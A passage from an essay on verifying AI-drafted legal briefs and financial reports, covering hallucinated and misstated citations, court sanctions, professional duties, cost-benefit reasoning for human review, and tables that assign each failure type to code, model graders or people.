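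The database can't provide a failure rate because it leaves out every error that nobody noticed. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. Judges and opponents can find an invented case with a quick search, but they have to read a real one to discover that a brief misstates it. The decline may therefore partly reflect a shift towards errors that are harder to detect. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

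Of the 50 most recent cases in an early-May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, 40 were labeled as involving at least one invented case and 21 as involving a false quotation or a misrepresented authority. In six, the only listed problems were false quotations from real cases or misrepresentations of them, so a lookup that only tested whether a case exists would have passed all six filings. The labels have no category for adverse authority that a lawyer left out, so the database doesn't show how common such omissions are.

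Specialist legal research software doesn't remove the risk. The database lists products from LexisNexis or CoCounsel in three of the 50 cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

In March 2026 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each over briefs with more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. They also had to pay their opponents' legal fees for the appeal and double costs, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). Most fines are smaller. The database lists a sum for nine of the US cases among the 50, with a median of $2,500 and a maximum of $17,200.

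Other consequences can be much worse than the fine, and some fall on the client. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case because of false citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a Massachusetts judge barred a lawyer from continuing to represent the plaintiffs. An Iowa appeals court treated a party's arguments as waived because the party cited no valid authority for them.

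### The duty to read what a brief cites

A US lawyer who signs a federal court filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. The Sixth Circuit went further in the Tennessee case, *Whiting v. City of Athens*. It said that no filing should contain a citation, however generated, that a lawyer has not personally read and verified, though it did not find that the lawyers had used AI. At least one state has also changed its court rules to require filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

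The duty can fall on someone who had little time to carry it out. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had violated professional rules over AI-invented authorities in one brief. The local lawyer had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge sanctioned only the other two, though a firm can't count on the same leniency.

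A firm that considered only its own fines might not pay for the reading this duty requires. Suppose that reading a cited passage takes ten minutes and costs $50, that one citation in 200 still misstates its case after the automatic checks, and that the lawyer would notice four in five of these errors. Reading then saves the firm money only if a misstated case costs it more than $12,500, which is five times the median fine. Lost cases and damage to a lawyer's reputation would often push the loss above that figure. Even when the loss would be smaller, as with a minor citation for an undisputed point, the lawyer still has to read the passage. That seems right, since a false citation also wastes the time of the judge and the opponent, which the firm's calculation leaves out.

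The formula may justify a more thorough search for adverse authority than a lawyer's duty of disclosure requires. The American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer to disclose directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if the other side has not done so, but only if the lawyer knows of it. Suppose that 5% of AI-drafted briefs omit an important adverse case, and that a separate search costs $600 per brief and finds half of these omissions. The search pays for itself if an omission costs more than $24,000, which it easily could in a large commercial dispute.

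### A design for the court filing

| Failure | Grader | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | Exact check against a court database, then a wider search for anything not found | The question has a definite answer, but databases have gaps |
| Altered quotation | Exact check against the text of the opinion, then a lawyer for every mismatch | Code finds changed words, but can't tell whether the change is legitimate |
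| Misstated holding | A lawyer who reads the cited passage, with a model grader to flag likely errors | The case is real, so a lookup passes it, and courts expect a lawyer to have read it |
| Overturned case | A citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treat a case | Nothing in the original opinion shows that a later court overturned it |
| Missing adverse authority | A second lawyer or AI agent that searches without seeing the draft | The brief contains nothing to check |

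This largely follows Hicks's proposal, which assigns misstated cases to careful reading and weak arguments to a lawyer who knows the client. Hicks does not list missing adverse authority, but describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Those errors also need a lawyer, because a brief can contain them even when every case it cites is real.

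A quick read may not reveal that a brief misstates a case. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a real case can pass a citator search, and a skim may confirm that it concerns a related area of law. The lawyer should have to mark the sentence in the opinion that supports the brief's claim, and the citation fails if there isn't one.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a correction that should influence how a firm handles a failed quotation check. After learning that quotations in a filing did not exist, a lawyer submitted a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and more than 200 trained employees.

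An exact check would have passed the corrected version, because it no longer contained quotations. So when a quotation fails the check, a lawyer should open the case and review the whole argument that depends on it. The lawyer should also review the argument when the database can't find a case, because replacing an invented case with a real one on the same subject would pass the lookup without making the argument any sounder.

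Every draft of a brief could first go through the automatic checks. Any citation that fails goes to the lawyer who wrote that part, and a second lawyer has to approve the correction. A model grader then compares each remaining citation with the text of the opinion and ranks the citations by how doubtful they look. The signing lawyer reads all of them, starting with the most doubtful, so that if time runs short, the least doubtful ones get less attention. Meanwhile, the person searching for adverse authority starts from a short statement of the legal question and compares the results with the brief only at the end.

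The firm should also stop adding citations a fixed time before the deadline, perhaps one day, and run the automatic checks again on the final version. If the signing lawyer hasn't read a citation by then, the firm has to remove it or ask the court for more time. For a filing about an important right or a large sum, a second lawyer could read the citations on which the main argument depends.

### What goes wrong in financial reports

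Finance appears to have no public equivalent of Charlotin's database. Banks rarely have a reason to announce that they found an invented figure in a credit memo, the document in which an analyst recommends for or against a loan. Two well-known failures come from related work. In January 2023 the news site CNET corrected 41 of 77 AI-drafted articles, mainly simple explanations of personal finance. One said that $10,000 at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year instead of $300. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government. The report cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

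Neither document was a set of accounts or a credit memo, and the CNET articles came from a system that is far out of date. The tests on company filings described earlier are closer to the task, but they used constructed questions or planted errors, so they don't measure how often such errors reach real reports. A bank therefore has to estimate its own failure rate from a sample of its memos.

The figures in a financial report can add up even when they are wrong. If a draft about Apple's 2025 results used 2024 figures for research, administration and their total, the sum would still be correct. Similarly, if a company leaves out an unpaid bill for $1 million, its liabilities are $1 million too low and its equity is $1 million too high, so the balance sheet still balances.

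A credit memo can have the same weakness. Suppose a memo lists $600,000 a year available for debt payments and $400,000 a year in payments due. Its calculations are all correct, and the ratio of 1.5 is above the bank's minimum of 1.25. But the memo leaves out $150,000 a year that the borrower now has to pay on a loan it guaranteed for another company. The true ratio is 1.09, so the bank should refuse the loan or change its terms.

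### Who answers for a financial report

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. They can't pass this duty to an AI system. But the certification doesn't specify who must trace each figure to its source, so a company could rely on its executives' reading and its usual controls. Given the lawsuits and lost investor confidence that a misstated annual report can cause, the formula would justify much more checking than that.

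Credit memos fall mainly under the bank's own policy and its supervisors. In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance asking banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people with enough independence to get changes made. The guidance covered testing and monitoring models but did not require a person to read each document a model produces. Bank supervision rules have been changing since 2025, so a bank needs to confirm what applies now before relying on the 2011 text.

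The European Union's AI Act treats systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. It requires people with suitable training and authority to oversee these systems, and mentions the danger of relying on their output too readily. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, so the date may have changed.

The law may require oversight for loans where an extra check isn't worth its cost, and not for loans where it is. Suppose an independent search for liabilities costs $300, one memo in 100 omits an important liability, and the search finds half of these. The search is then worth buying only if an omission costs more than $60,000. A lender can't lose that much on a $20,000 car loan, yet the AI Act's oversight duties cover systems that assess individual borrowers. A lender could easily lose that much on a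 $2 million loan to a company, but the Act's creditworthiness category doesn't include companies.

The difference makes sense because the Act protects people from unfair refusals, while the calculation covers only the lender's losses. A bank therefore can't use loan size alone to decide how carefully to check a memo about an individual, since a wrongly refused borrower may lose a home or a business at no cost to the bank.

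### A design for the financial report

| Failure | Grader | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total that does not add up | Exact check | Code can repeat the sum |
| Figure from the wrong period | Exact check against the dated figure in the source, with a model to identify the period the sentence refers to | A sum can't reveal the error if all its parts come from the same wrong year |
| Unsupported claim | Model grader with the source documents, then an analyst | The claim is present in the text, but someone has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough |
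| Omitted liability | An analyst who searches records outside the draft, with code to compare the results | The totals can be right without it |

Each tagged figure in a public company's filing is labeled with the period it covers, which makes the second check fairly simple. A private borrower's accounts may instead arrive as a scanned document or a spreadsheet with unclear headings. In that case, the code should return no verdict and send the figure to an analyst, as VeriFin does when it can't find a documented source.

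The drafting system should have to attach a source passage to every factual statement to help the model grader find unsupported claims. Code can reject a statement with no passage, or with a passage that doesn't appear in the source. The model then judges whether the passage supports the statement. "Sales rose 8%" is easy to check this way, but adding "because customers prefer the new product" requires evidence about the cause, which the accounts probably don't contain. An analyst should find that evidence or delete the explanation.

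Auditors look for omitted liabilities by checking payments made after the period ends, since a bill paid in January may belong to the previous year. They also read board minutes and contracts, and ask the company's lawyers about claims against it. A model can search hundreds of contracts for guarantees, leases and penalties much faster than an analyst, but it may miss some. The analyst should therefore build a separate list from loan registers and later payments before seeing the model's results. Code can then compare both lists with the report.

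Some liabilities will still require judgement. Under US accounting rules, a company must record a loss from a lawsuit if the loss is probable and the company can estimate it, and must generally disclose the claim if a loss is reasonably possible. A lookup can't determine how likely the company is to lose, so the claim should go to an accountant and a lawyer. The executives who certify the report should see any disagreement between them.

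Whether to escalate a credit memo should depend partly on how close the borrower is to the limit. A borrower with a ratio of 4 could have a large omitted debt and still qualify, while one with a ratio of 1.3 would fail after a small correction. The bank could have a second analyst search for liabilities whenever the loan is large or a plausible omission would change the decision. The ratio used to trigger this search must come from figures that code has already checked, because an error in the memo could otherwise let a weak borrower skip the search.
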